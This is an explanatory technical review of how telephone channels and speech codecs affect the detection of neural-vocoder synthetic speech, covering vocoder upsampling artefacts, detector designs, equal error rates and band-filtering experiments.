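# Telephone-channel simulation and the detection of neural-vocoder speech

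## Neural vocoders, telephone channels and detection scores

A neural vocoder is a neural network that turns a compact description of speech into a waveform. Most programs that generate artificial voices run one as their last step. The vocoder leaves small irregularities in the signal, called artefacts, that recordings of human speakers lack. A detector is a program that scores a recording as bona fide (spoken by a human) or synthetic, and it can use artefacts that a listener would never notice.

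Telephone fraud is one of the main reasons for building detectors. *WaveFake* (Frank and Schönherr, 2021) opens with a case in which criminals used a generated voice to impersonate the chief executive of a UK company and took $243,000. But a phone call narrows the frequency range of speech, compresses what remains and sometimes loses pieces of it. If the traces of synthesis are faint, these losses might hide them from a detector.

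Some evidence suggests that speech codecs make detection less accurate. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built a simple classifier on 36 acoustic measurements. Its error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test speech had gone through codecs that were absent from its training. The error rate of a version with only four measurements, all of the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%, so the other 32 measurements no longer helped on coded speech. Yet Frank and Schönherr reported near-perfect detection after a software phone simulation for one type of detector, and large errors for another. Judging what such results mean for fraud requires knowing what the vocoder adds to a signal, what the telephone removes, and how researchers count the errors.

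### From text to waveform

Text-to-speech systems typically work in two stages. First, a network converts the text to a mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the speech has in each frequency band at each moment. A vocoder then turns this table into a waveform.

To compute a mel spectrogram from a recording, software cuts the sound into short overlapping frames of, say, 20 milliseconds. A Fourier transform splits each frame into its frequencies, and the software squares their magnitudes. It then adds up the energy within a bank of overlapping filters, which it spaces evenly on the mel scale, an approximation of human hearing:

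mel(f) = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

On this scale, 8,000 Hz is 2,840 mels and 4,000 Hz is 2,146 mels, so about three quarters of the filters are in the lower half of the frequency range.

Squaring the magnitudes discards the phase, which is the position of each component wave in its cycle, and the filters merge neighbouring frequencies, most heavily at the top of the range. Many different waveforms therefore fit the same mel spectrogram, and the vocoder must generate one of them. Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, attribute the difficulty of recovering a waveform to this loss. A vocoder replaces the missing information with what its training made likely, so its output differs slightly from a recording of a human voice.

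Neural vocoders differ in how they generate the waveform. Autoregressive vocoders such as WaveNet generate it one sample at a time, each from the samples before it. Diffusion vocoders such as WaveGrad start from noise and remove it in steps. MelGAN, Parallel WaveGAN and HiFi-GAN are generative adversarial networks. During training, a second network learns to distinguish their output from real speech, while the vocoder learns to make the two harder to tell apart. WaveGlow is flow-based and transforms noise into speech through a chain of reversible steps.

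To isolate the vocoder's effect, Sun and colleagues took 13,201 recordings of human speech, computed the mel spectrogram of each, and used six vocoders to turn it back into sound. They call this self-vocoding. The speaker, words and timing stay the same in every copy, so any consistent difference from the original comes from the conversion to a mel spectrogram and back. Frank and Schönherr made most of their dataset the same way.

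Voice conversion, which makes one person's recorded speech sound like another's, often shares the second stage. Recent systems alter the mel spectrogram of the input recording and pass it to a neural vocoder. A detector that recognises the vocoder can therefore catch both techniques, regardless of how the mel spectrogram was produced. This is useful because, according to Sun and colleagues, genuine recordings are unlikely to have passed through a neural vocoder.

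That premise is getting weaker because some newer speech generators end in the decoder of a neural codec, a network that people can also use to compress ordinary recordings. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) covers detectors trained on real speech passed through such codecs as a stand-in for synthetic speech. These detectors were the most fragile under neural compression because they had learned to classify speech with codec traces as fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, likewise found that two neural codecs at low bit rates mainly harmed the recognition of bona fide speech. The established telephone codecs contain no such neural network, but they also leave traces.

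### One sentence through a phone call

Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, expect a fraudster calling a bank to generate phrases like "I'd like to transfer some money". When a person speaks this sentence, the microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, coloured by the device and the room. Classic telephony then keeps only the frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz, which removes the lowest harmonics of the voice and most of the energy in the *s* of "transfer" and "some".

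Next the telephone samples the signal 8,000 times a second. This rate can only capture frequencies below 4,000 Hz, because identifying a wave takes more than two samples per cycle. GlobalSpec's *Computer Telephony Encyclopedia* derives the 0 to 4 kHz range of digital telephony from this rule, the Nyquist theorem. At this rate, a 5,000 Hz tone produces the same samples as a 3,000 Hz tone, and no later processing can tell them apart. Engineers therefore filter out everything above 4,000 Hz before sampling. A simulation that drops samples without filtering first would fold high-frequency artefacts down into the speech band, whereas a real call would have removed them.

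The telephone then has to encode the samples. The simplest method is G.711, defined in the ITU's *Pulse code modulation (PCM) of voice frequencies* (1988), which is still in force. *RTP Profile for Audio and Video Conferences with Minimal Control* (Schulzrinne and Casner, 2003) describes G.711 as giving each sample eight bits on a logarithmic scale, in one of two variants, A-law and mu-law. The mu-law curve maps a sample of size x, between 0 and 1, to ln(1 + 255x) / ln 256, so a sample at 1% of full volume lands at 23% of the code range. The steps are therefore finer for quiet sounds than for loud ones, and the rounding error rises and falls with the volume of the speech. This error could hide a faint artefact in a loud vowel but leave the same artefact intact in a quieter passage.

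GSM full rate, from the early European mobile networks, compresses speech much more than G.711. It encodes each 20-millisecond frame of 160 samples in 260 bits, where G.711 uses 1,280. Eight of the numbers it sends describe a filter that imitates the vocal tract. For each quarter of the frame, it also sends a delay and a strength for the repetition of the pitch, some scaling information, and 13 three-bit pulses. The decoder receives 52 pulses in place of 160 samples and rebuilds a waveform from them. In that respect it resembles a vocoder, and it processes human and synthetic speech in the same way.

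AMR, its successor in mobile telephony, has eight bit rates. Sjoberg, Westerlund and colleagues explain in *RTP Payload Format and File Storage Format for the Adaptive Multi-Rate (AMR)* (2007) that the network can switch between them during a call as conditions change. During pauses, AMR can send only a few parameters, from which the receiver generates soft "comfort noise". The sound between two phrases may therefore come from the receiving decoder, whether the speech is human or synthetic.

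Internet calls often use Opus, which *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin, Vos and Terriberry, 2012) describes as scaling from narrowband speech at 6 kbit/s to stereo music at 510 kbit/s. A codec's name is therefore a poor guide to how much of the signal arrives.

| Codec | Sampling rate | Ceiling from sampling | Bit rate | Bits per 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 (A-law, mu-law) | 8 kHz | 4 kHz | 64 kbit/s | 1,280 |
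| GSM full rate | 8 kHz | 4 kHz | 13 kbit/s | 260 |
| AMR | 8 kHz | 4 kHz | 4.75–12.2 kbit/s | 95–244 |
| G.722 | 16 kHz | 8 kHz | 64 kbit/s | 1,280 |
| AMR-WB | 16 kHz | 8 kHz | 6.6–23.85 kbit/s | 132–477 |
| Opus | varies | varies | 6–510 kbit/s | 120–10,200 |

On an internet connection, encoded speech travels in packets that each hold 20 milliseconds by default. If one fails to arrive, the receiver must fill a gap of 160 samples at the 8 kHz rate. Some senders guard against this by attaching a more heavily compressed copy of the previous packet to each new one. An AMR decoder can also salvage the less sensitive bits of a damaged frame. In both cases, the decoder produces part of the repaired speech. The decoded waveform then goes to the bank employee and, if the bank has one, the detector. If a call crosses several networks, the speech may be encoded and decoded more than once.

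Wideband calls keep higher frequencies than narrowband calls. The IETF, which sets internet standards, uses "narrowband" for speech sampled at 8 kHz and "wideband" for speech sampled at 16 kHz, which can hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. G.722 and AMR-WB both sample at 16 kHz, although the G.722 standard specifies only 7 kHz of audio. So a wideband call can carry artefacts between 4,000 and about 7,000 Hz that a narrowband call removes, and Frank and Schönherr found that vocoded speech differs from real speech especially at higher frequencies. This advantage holds only if every link in the chain is wideband, because a single narrowband link removes the upper half of the spectrum, and converting the audio back to 16 kHz does not restore it.

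### Simulation, real transmission and fraud

Researchers can put speech through a telephone channel in several ways, which vary considerably in realism. The easiest is channel simulation, in which software imitates a call. In *Making high-fidelity audio sound like it came through the phone*, the programmer JonLuca describes a very simple method. He resampled a recording to about 8 kHz, deleted everything below 200 Hz and above 3,400 Hz, and found that the result sounded almost exactly like a phone call. The method doesn't simulate a codec or packet loss. A reader also found that the script confused frequencies with positions in the Fourier transform. Uncorrected, it would have deleted everything below 800 Hz and left the top of the band unchanged. Listeners may accept the output of both the corrected and uncorrected scripts as telephone audio, but the two outputs would test a detector quite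 differently.

Better simulators exist, but researchers do not always use all their features. The open-source simulator in *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems* (2021) can add noise, telephone and audio codecs, and the acoustic responses of devices and rooms. For their augmented dataset, the researchers used 12 of its 74 device responses and left out noise, audio codecs and room reverberation. A "simulated channel" can therefore be anything from a single filter to a fairly complete chain, and even a complete chain includes only the distortions its programmer thought of.

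Real transmission sends audio through an actual telephone or internet-calling system and records what arrives. In *Phonespoof*, Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and colleagues (2019) collected a telephone-channel dataset on the grounds that earlier work had used only codec programs and other emulations. According to the paper's abstract, these do not quite match real telephone attacks.

The best-known benchmark of transmitted speech comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers sent bona fide and synthetic utterances over internet-calling links, some within a local network and some from France to Italy or Singapore. For one condition, they placed calls from a mobile phone in Spain over the public telephone network. They could neither control nor identify the codecs along the way, so no simulation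 would have included the same conversions.

This benchmark leaves out the caller's end of the call. *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines the task so that synthetic speech enters the line directly, without first travelling through air, and the organisers added no background noise. A fraudster may also feed the speech in directly, over a cable or Bluetooth, or may hold a phone up to a loudspeaker. Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft call this choice the presentation of the fake. Using a loudspeaker adds the loudspeaker's distortion, the room's echo and the response of the phone's microphone before the signal reaches the telephone network.

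In a real fraud call, the fraudster picks the voice tool and the phrases to suit the aim, and the synthetic speech comes in short turns of a live conversation. Staged calls with role-playing participants can reproduce much of this, but the organisers still decide who takes part and what the fraudsters are trying to achieve. Recordings of actual crimes would avoid that limitation but are hard to get, as Frank and Schönherr note of malicious data generally. They also tend to lack labels for the synthetic speech, because without the fraudster's files an investigator may be unable to establish which parts of a call were synthetic, let alone which vocoder produced them.

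### How detectors turn speech into a score

The oldest of the common designs summarises the spectrum and fits a statistical model to the summary. The software computes a spectrogram, passes it through a bank of filters, takes logarithms and compresses the result into a few coefficients per frame. Mel-scale filters produce mel frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), while evenly spaced filters produce linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs), which keep more detail at high frequencies. Frank and Schönherr used 20 coefficients per frame, along with their first and second time derivatives.

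They then fitted two Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), one to bona fide and one to synthetic speech. Each describes its class as a blend of 128 bell-shaped clusters. The score of a recording X is the difference

Λ(X) = log p(X | bona fide) − log p(X | synthetic)

and a high value speaks for a human speaker. The model has few parts and largely ignores the order of the frames. It also depends on the chosen frequency range. For the telephone task, the ASVspoof organisers restricted their GMM baselines to frequencies below 4 kHz, so those detectors never had access to the band that a narrowband call removes.

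RawNet2 works directly on the waveform, usually a stretch of about four seconds. It passes the waveform through a fixed bank of filters, six blocks of convolutional layers, a recurrent layer that gathers information over time, and a final layer that decides between the classes. Sun and colleagues chose it because precomputed features such as LFCCs may already have lost some of the vocoder's traces. However, nothing restricts the network to vocoder artefacts, so it can also learn quirks of the training recordings that a phone line would alter.

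More recent detectors often build on self-supervised front ends such as Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 and Microsoft's WavLM. These large networks learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech by predicting hidden parts of it. A much smaller network then uses their internal representations to learn to separate bona fide from synthetic speech. Delgado and colleagues used a WavLM model with about 317 million parameters and kept all of them fixed while training the classifier. For comparison, they built a network with 3.55 million parameters that takes mel spectrograms as input.

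### Error rates

Whatever the design, the output is a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the number counts as an alarm. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to speech that seems more synthetic, and that it has scored ten recordings:

- bona fide: 5, 11, 20, 32, 85
- synthetic: 40, 72, 78, 91, 96

With the threshold at 50, the detector flags one of the five bona fide recordings (the 85) and passes one of the five synthetic ones (the 40). The false alarm rate is the share of bona fide recordings that a detector flags, here 20%. The missed detection rate is the share of synthetic recordings that it passes, also 20%. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal, so this detector has an EER of 20%. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. An EER well above 50% means that the detector tends to give bona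 fide recordings higher scores than synthetic ones.

Now let a phone call lower every score by 30 points, a made-up shift but not an implausible one:

| Recordings | Threshold | False alarm rate | Missed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Clean | 88 | 0% | 60% |
| After the call | 50 | 20% | 60% |
| After the call | 30 | 20% | 20% |

The EER is 20% both before and after the call, because the order of the scores has not changed and a threshold of 30 makes the two error rates equal again. Finding that threshold requires labelled telephone recordings. A bank that had set its threshold at 50 using clean speech would miss three of the five fakes after the call. The EER measures how well a detector separates the classes when the threshold suits the test data, so a channel can make an existing threshold unsuitable without changing the EER.

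The second row matters as much in practice. If the threshold is raised to avoid the false alarm at 85, the same detector misses 60% of the fakes. Call centres have roughly this need to avoid false alarms, because nearly all their callers are genuine. If one call in 10,000 were synthetic, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about a hundred false alarms for every fake. Delgado and colleagues therefore treat the missed detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1% as more meaningful than the EER, which they report mainly for comparison with other work. Measuring that rate reliably requires many genuine calls, because with only 100, a single recording decides whether the detector meets the 1% limit.

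Papers define "miss" and "false alarm" differently. Yamagishi and colleagues treat accepting bona fide speech as the detector's task, so in their formulas a "miss" is a human speaker rejected and a "false alarm" is a fake accepted, the reverse of the usage here.

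## Measurements of the signal: where vocoder artefacts lie in the spectrum

Whether a vocoder artefact can survive a classic phone call depends mainly on whether its frequency lies in the phone band, roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. For one family of artefacts, the vocoder's design fixes the possible frequencies, so a few divisions are enough to calculate them without measuring a recording.

### How upsampling creates tones and copies

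A mel spectrogram has far fewer time steps than the waveform has samples, so a vocoder has to upsample it. *MelGAN* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2019) describes a vocoder that produces 256 audio samples for each spectrogram frame. Its four upsampling layers increase the rate by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2, for a total of 256.

Each of these layers is a transposed convolution. A layer with factor s, called its stride, first puts s − 1 zeros after every value it receives. It then slides a short list of learned weights, the kernel, along the result to fill the gaps. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, work out the effect on a constant input μ:

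y[sm + r] = μ × G_r

Here m counts the input values, r is the position between two of them (from 0 to s − 1), and G_r is the sum of every s-th kernel weight, starting from position r. If these sums differ, a constant input comes out as a pattern that repeats every s samples. For example, with a stride of 2 and a kernel of 1, 1, 1, the sums are 2 and 1, so an input of all ones becomes 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, which is a tone. Constant components are common inside a vocoder because many layers add a fixed number to their values or treat positive and negative values differently, which leaves a nonzero average.

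Kumar and colleagues knew of the problem from image generation, where it causes checkerboard patterns. They made each kernel twice as long as its stride and thought this solved the problem, because every output then sums the same number of weights. The sums can still differ, however, if the weights are unequal. A kernel of 0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 with a stride of 2 gives sums of 1.4 and 1.1, so a weaker tone remains. Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020), in *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, fed white noise to an untrained MelGAN and found constant tones in the output, visible as horizontal lines in the spectrogram.

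Training can adjust the weights until the tones cancel, but it doesn't always. Pons and colleagues trained several versions of Demucs, a network that separates the instruments in a song, and the versions with transposed convolutions performed about as well as any other. Informal listening still revealed tones, especially in silent passages and in sounds unlike the training data. In a phone call, silent passages are a poor place to look for these tones, because an AMR decoder may fill them with its own comfort noise.

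Inserting zeros also copies the original spectrum around every multiple of the layer's input rate, partly as a mirror image. Audio engineers normally filter out these copies, but Pons and colleagues note that neural synthesisers often stack upsampling layers without such filters. Later layers then copy the tones of earlier ones, so a few layers can produce a comb of evenly spaced lines.

Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, proved that such layers produce small peaks in the spectrum. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026), the pattern of peaks depends only on the architecture, not on the training data or the weights. That seems right for the positions of the peaks, but their strength depends on the learned filters, as Liu and Liu point out, and a peak can be too weak to measure.

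### A worked example at 22,050 Hz

Take a vocoder with MelGAN's factors that produces 22,050 samples per second. The input rate of layer j is the final sampling rate F divided by the factors of that layer and all later ones:

R_j = F / (s_j × s_(j+1) × … × s_L)

where L is the number of layers. A layer can add tones at multiples of its input rate, up to half its output rate.

| Layer | Factor | Input rate | Possible tones between 300 and 3,400 Hz |
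|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 22,050 / 256 ≈ 86 Hz | multiples of 86 Hz, from 345 to 3,359 Hz, after copying by later layers |
| 2 | 8 | 22,050 / 32 ≈ 689 Hz | 689, 1,378, 2,067 and 2,756 Hz |
| 3 | 2 | 22,050 / 4 = 5,512.5 Hz | none |
| 4 | 2 | 22,050 / 2 = 11,025 Hz | none |

A classic telephone line can therefore carry tones from the first two layers but none from the last two. A wideband call that keeps audio up to 7,000 Hz would also carry the third layer's tone at 5,512.5 Hz. A narrowband simulation that skipped the filter before resampling would fold this tone down to 8,000 − 5,512.5 = 2,487.5 Hz.

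The third layer can leave traces in the phone band through mirror images, even though its own tone lies outside that band. If the layer receives a component at 2,500 Hz, a copy can appear at 5,512.5 − 2,500 = 3,012.5 Hz, which a phone call preserves.

Other upsampling factors put the tones at different frequencies. For a music system that works at 16,000 Hz, Kumar and colleagues used factors of 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2, which give input rates of 20, 200, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 Hz. The third layer's tone would lie at 2,000 Hz, well inside the phone band.

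The calculation gives the tones' frequencies but not their strengths. Within the phone band, the tones overlap with the loudest parts of the voice, and lines 86 Hz apart look rather like the harmonics of a deep voice. The usual analysis can also easily miss them, because a 20-millisecond frame separates frequencies only if they are at least about 50 Hz apart, so it smears a narrow line across neighbouring frequencies. To measure such lines, Liu and Liu used ten-second stretches of audio, which give a spacing of 0.1 Hz.

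### What finished vocoders change

Frank and Schönherr measured trained vocoders instead of calculating. Most of their comparisons are between clips from LJSPEECH, in which one woman reads from non-fiction books, and vocoded copies of the same clips.

In the spectrograms, MelGAN and WaveGlow produced a repeating horizontal pattern, which in MelGAN's case probably comes from upsampling tones. The other vocoders, whose training also penalised errors in the spectrum, did not seem to produce it, although several of them are variants of MelGAN. All of them still deviated from the original where it had little energy and at higher frequencies. These differences were visible in the plots but generally inaudible.

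Frank and Schönherr then plotted the average energy at each frequency. The curves for real and vocoded speech had the same overall shape and differed most clearly at high frequencies. However, the plots show the difference relative to the energy of the original speech, which is low at high frequencies, so a small absolute error there becomes a large relative one. The plots show that a narrowband call removes the most conspicuous differences, but not whether the smaller ones below 4,000 Hz would be enough for a detector.

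A comparison by Sun and colleagues gives some reason to expect errors in the lower half of the spectrum too. They subtracted the mel spectrogram of a recording from those of its vocoded copies and found visible differences. The vocoders had received the recording's mel spectrogram as input, so they failed to reproduce information they were given, which missing phase cannot explain. Most mel filters cover the lower half of the spectrum.

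For 10,000 of the LJSPEECH clips and their copies, Frank and Schönherr also computed the pitch and the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency weighted by magnitude:

| Speech | Average pitch (Hz) | Standard deviation of pitch (Hz) | Spectral centroid (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 137.6 | 49.6 | 2,368 |
| WaveGlow | 135.8 | 47.4 | 2,423 |
| Full-band MelGAN | 135.2 | 48.9 | 2,362 |
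| HiFi-GAN | 133.6 | 48.1 | 2,375 |
| MelGAN | 133.5 | 47.0 | 2,415 |
| Multi-band MelGAN | 133.5 | 48.2 | 2,415 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 131.0 | 47.1 | 2,348 |
| MelGAN, large version | 130.9 | 46.2 | 2,356 |

The centroid went up for four vocoders and down for three, but every vocoder lowered the pitch and made it less varied. The shift is small compared with the variation in pitch within the original speech, which is at least seven times as large, so the average pitch of a single recording would be weak evidence that a vocoder made it. The measured average of 137.6 Hz is low for a woman, whose speaking voice is typically nearer 200 Hz, so the figures may include frames where there was no clear pitch or the software chose the wrong one. If so, part of the difference could come from how the software handles noisy sounds.

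If the pitch difference is real, a phone call would not necessarily remove it. A line that cuts everything below 300 Hz removes the fundamental, the component at the pitch frequency itself, but a voice also has harmonics at multiples of that frequency. With a pitch of 137.6 Hz, the line removes the components at 137.6 and 275.2 Hz and keeps those at 412.8, 550.4, 688 Hz and so on. These are still 137.6 Hz apart, and their sum still repeats 137.6 times a second.

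Software can find this repetition without the fundamental. Frank and Schönherr used normalised cross-correlation, which shifts the waveform against itself and finds the shift that gives the best match. At the telephone's 8,000 samples per second, that shift is about 58 samples for a pitch of 137.6 Hz and about 60 for MelGAN's 133.5 Hz. Codec designers have good reason to preserve this period because listeners notice errors in it, and GSM full rate transmits it explicitly as a delay.

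### High-frequency detail in detectors

A difference in average spectra may be too small or too irregular to classify individual recordings, and a detector may use something else entirely. Frank and Schönherr also tested how well their GMM detectors worked with LFCCs and with MFCCs. They trained one detector for each combination of vocoder and feature and tested each on ten sets of synthetic speech. All audio had a sampling rate of 16 kHz, so the detectors could not use anything above 8,000 Hz.

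LFCC detectors had a lower average EER than MFCC detectors for each of the seven training vocoders. The best LFCC detector, trained on Full-band MelGAN, averaged 6.2%, while the MFCC detector trained on the same vocoder averaged 36.0%. The best MFCC detector, trained on WaveGlow, averaged 21.4%. Frank and Schönherr suspected that LFCCs did better because they keep more high-frequency detail. About half of the LFCC filters lie above 4,000 Hz, compared with about a quarter of the MFCC filters.

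This makes it likely that the upper band contains useful evidence, but both features cover the whole range, so the comparison does not isolate the phone band. LFCCs also did worse than MFCCs in some tests, although the paper describes them as strictly better. On the two Japanese test sets, which have a different speaker, the detectors trained on MelGAN had EERs of 38.4% and 53.3% with LFCCs, compared with 7.7% and 7.4% with MFCCs. High-frequency detail can apparently make a detector less accurate on a new speaker and language.

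Frank and Schönherr used BlurIG, a method that estimates how much each input value contributes to a score, to examine four LFCC detectors on one real recording. In their reading, the detectors for Full-band MelGAN and the large MelGAN relied mostly on high frequencies, while those for Multi-band MelGAN and Parallel WaveGAN also used low ones.

If so, some detectors would have something left to work with after a call. But the maps show cepstral coefficients, and each of these combines all the filters:

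c_r = Σ_k log X_k × cos(π r (k + 0.5) / K)

where X_k is the energy in filter k, K is the number of filters, and the sum runs over all of them. A low r captures the broad slope of the spectrum and a high r its fine ripples, in both cases across the entire range. The height of a point on the map therefore isn't a frequency, which makes the maps weak evidence about low frequencies.

### Testing one band at a time

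Filtering the speech locates the evidence more directly. In *An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient spoofing countermeasure*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) used the ASVspoof 2019 database, which labels its synthesis and voice-conversion methods A01 to A19. They kept only one frequency band of the audio, retrained their detectors on it and measured the EER. They repeated this for every pair of lower and upper limits, in steps of 400 Hz up to 8,000 Hz.

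Of the six methods examined closely, A07, A16 and A19 could be detected with an EER near zero from the 7,600 to 8,000 Hz band alone. For A13 and A14, the most useful evidence was at low frequencies. For A17, the evidence was spread over most of the spectrum, and neither of the two detectors did especially well.

Tak and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a detector whose features, constant-Q cepstral coefficients, normally give extra weight to high frequencies. When they shifted the weight to low frequencies, the EER fell from 26.2% to 4.2% for A13 and from 10.9% to 0.7% for A14, but rose from 0.04% to 29.5% for A19. So the phone band can contain strong evidence of synthesis that a detector can miss because its features emphasise another band.

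The evidence at the top of the spectrum is somewhat doubtful, because preliminary checks suggested that it was "nothing more than band-limiting effects" from the synthesis methods or their training data. The synthetic speech seems to have stopped just short of 8,000 Hz. A narrowband call also removes the energy near 8,000 Hz from every human caller's speech, so a detector that treats missing energy there as a sign of synthesis may raise false alarms as well as miss fakes.

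None of the six methods generated its waveform with a neural vocoder. A07 used WORLD and A14 used STRAIGHT, both older vocoders built from signal-processing rules, and the others filtered or joined pieces of existing speech. The study therefore shows that artefacts can be confined to a narrow band, but it does not show where neural vocoders leave theirs.

Neural vocoders leave traces distinctive enough to identify them. In *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio*, Yan, Yi and colleagues (2022) generated Mandarin speech with eight vocoders, six of them neural, and trained networks to identify which one had produced each utterance. The test set had 28,000 utterances from speakers not in the training set. The best network, which used LFCCs, reached 99.99% on the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall. With MFCCs, which represent high frequencies more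 coarsely, the same type of network still reached 98.35%, so coarse detail at high frequencies was nearly enough to identify the vocoder.

Yan and colleagues included no real speech in this task, so the scores aren't detection rates. The vocoders also came from five software packages, and a network could have learned differences between the packages. Multi-band MelGAN (80.9%), Parallel WaveGAN (91.3%) and HiFi-GAN (93.7%) were the hardest to identify, averaged over all networks and features, and all three came from the same package. But they are also similar in design, which could equally explain the confusion.

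### Current synthesis systems

Most of these vocoders date from 2021 or earlier. Many newer generators end in a neural codec's decoder, which receives a sequence of tokens from a language model, as *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* describes. Like the vocoders, this decoder must raise a low rate to a high one, so the arithmetic of upsampling still applies.

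Liu and Liu found the predicted tones in two recent systems. OpenVoice has the same factors and sampling rate as the worked example, so its third layer can add a tone at 5,512.5 Hz. CosyVoice2 works at 24,000 Hz and builds its waveform from short overlapping frames that start every four samples, which can produce a tone at 24,000 / 4 = 6,000 Hz. An earlier layer has a peak at 2,000 Hz, and its mirror image around 12,000 Hz, the next multiple of 6,000 Hz, lies at 12,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. In 200 recordings, narrow peaks appeared at both 6,000 and 10,000 Hz, and a narrowband call would remove both.

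Tones are less prominent in many other systems. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five small detectors, called experts, to recognise one artefact each. They used only real speech, to which they added the artefacts themselves. For the tonal expert, they added one or two narrow resonances between 1,000 and 8,000 Hz. Each expert gives a log-likelihood ratio, where 0 means the evidence favours neither side and 3 means it favours the artefact by about 20 to 1.

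On SpoofCeleb, a dataset based on recordings of celebrities outside the studio, the tonal expert gave about 3.0 for the two systems with WaveGlow. This fits the horizontal pattern in WaveFake, and Kumar and colleagues had already run WaveGlow's output through a denoiser to remove high-frequency artefacts. The value was near or below zero for most other systems. On ASVspoof 5, a benchmark with newer generators, the value averaged −0.11 for synthetic speech and −0.13 for real speech. The positive values came mainly from systems based on Toucan TTS. Some of these used HiFi-GAN, but so did several systems with negative values, so the vocoder alone doesn't predict strong tones. An expert trained on one or two resonances might also miss a comb of many faint lines.

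Listeners can hear the tones as ringing, which gives developers a reason to remove them. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) replaces the transposed convolutions in two recent designs with interpolation and filtering, which suppress both the tones and the mirrored copies. If such designs became common, a detector that depended on upsampling artefacts would lose its evidence, whether or not the speech had passed through a telephone channel.

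Two other artefacts were more persistent in the tests by Negroni and colleagues: oversmoothing, in which the resonances of the voice change too little from moment to moment, and degraded phase. On ASVspoof 5, the oversmoothing expert averaged 0.15 for synthetic speech and −0.16 for real speech, and the phase expert averaged 0.14 and −0.14. These scores are weak evidence, equivalent to odds of about 1.2 to 1. On SpoofCeleb, the oversmoothing expert scored real speech higher (0.31) than synthetic speech (0.24).

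Neither oversmoothing nor the phase artefact is confined to high frequencies. The main resonances of the voice lie below 4,000 Hz, so oversmoothing could survive a telephone call. Whether the phase artefact survives probably depends more on the codec. G.711 roughly preserves the shape of the waveform, whereas GSM full rate rebuilds it from a few pulses. Negroni and colleagues excluded the processed recordings in ASVspoof 5, so they did not test either expectation.

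Other recent measurements suggest that broad differences in the lower spectrum are faint. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) compares real and AI-generated parts of songs between 0 and 5,000 Hz. The smoothed average curves for vocals differed only very subtly, although smoothing hides the narrow peaks that upsampling creates. The shift to neural codecs also makes detectors generalise less well. Xu (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, compared 12 ways to represent the sound and obtained the best results on unseen codecs from the residual without the vocals. A telephone codec designed for speech might well discard this residual.

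Liu and Liu combined tones with LFCCs and measures of how the spectrum changes over time, and their detector achieved an EER of 0.021% on generators included in its training. When they tested it on a generator left out of training, the EER ranged from 0.014% for CosyVoice to 6.7% for MeloTTS. The speech was clean, at 16 kHz, with no lossy coding. The combined score does not show how much the tones contributed, or how much of the other features' contribution came from below 4,000 Hz.

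The frequencies that matter most for detection depend on the detector as well as the speech. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) removed one band at a time from speech mixed with background sounds. For synthetic speech, a detector based on XLS-R, a self-supervised speech network, depended most on the lowest band. Removing 0–800 Hz raised its EER from 21.2% to 32.5%, while removing 7,200–8,000 Hz raised it only to 22.4%. A detector based on the speech recogniser Whisper was most sensitive to the top band, and removing it raised the EER from 23.2% to 28.4%. Two detectors that combine Whisper's encoder with a large language model did slightly better without that band.

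Unlike Tak and colleagues, Ge and colleagues did not retrain the detectors after filtering. Some of the added errors may therefore arise because filtered speech differs from the training speech, not because evidence was lost. A fraud detector trained only on clean speech would have the same difficulty on the telephone. The XLS-R result suggests that such a detector need not depend on the upper band, although a classic telephone line would also remove frequencies below 300 Hz, which are part of the range the XLS-R detector relies on most. The detector in *SONAR* (2025), by contrast, exploits high-frequency artefacts, and its error rate rises steadily as the bandwidth shrinks.

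## Controlled tests: filtering, resampling and compressing speech

A phone call limits the bandwidth of speech, rounds its samples and encodes them, so a detector's error rate after a call doesn't show which step made detection harder. Researchers can separate the steps by applying one at a time to the same recordings. The results depend heavily on whether they also process the training speech this way, because a detector can make errors just because the input differs from its training data.

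### Lowering the sampling rate

*SONAR* trained a detector on ASVspoof 2019 speech at 16 kHz, then lowered the sampling rate of only the test recordings. These came from In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings from public sources. The EER was about 6% at 16 kHz and rose steadily as the rate fell, approaching 50% at 4 kHz.

Narrowband telephony corresponds to the 8 kHz setting, where the EER lies between these extremes. The 4 kHz setting removes everything above 2,000 Hz, whereas a classic phone line keeps frequencies up to 3,400 Hz, so the near-chance result at 4 kHz is not an estimate of how well the detector would work on telephone speech.

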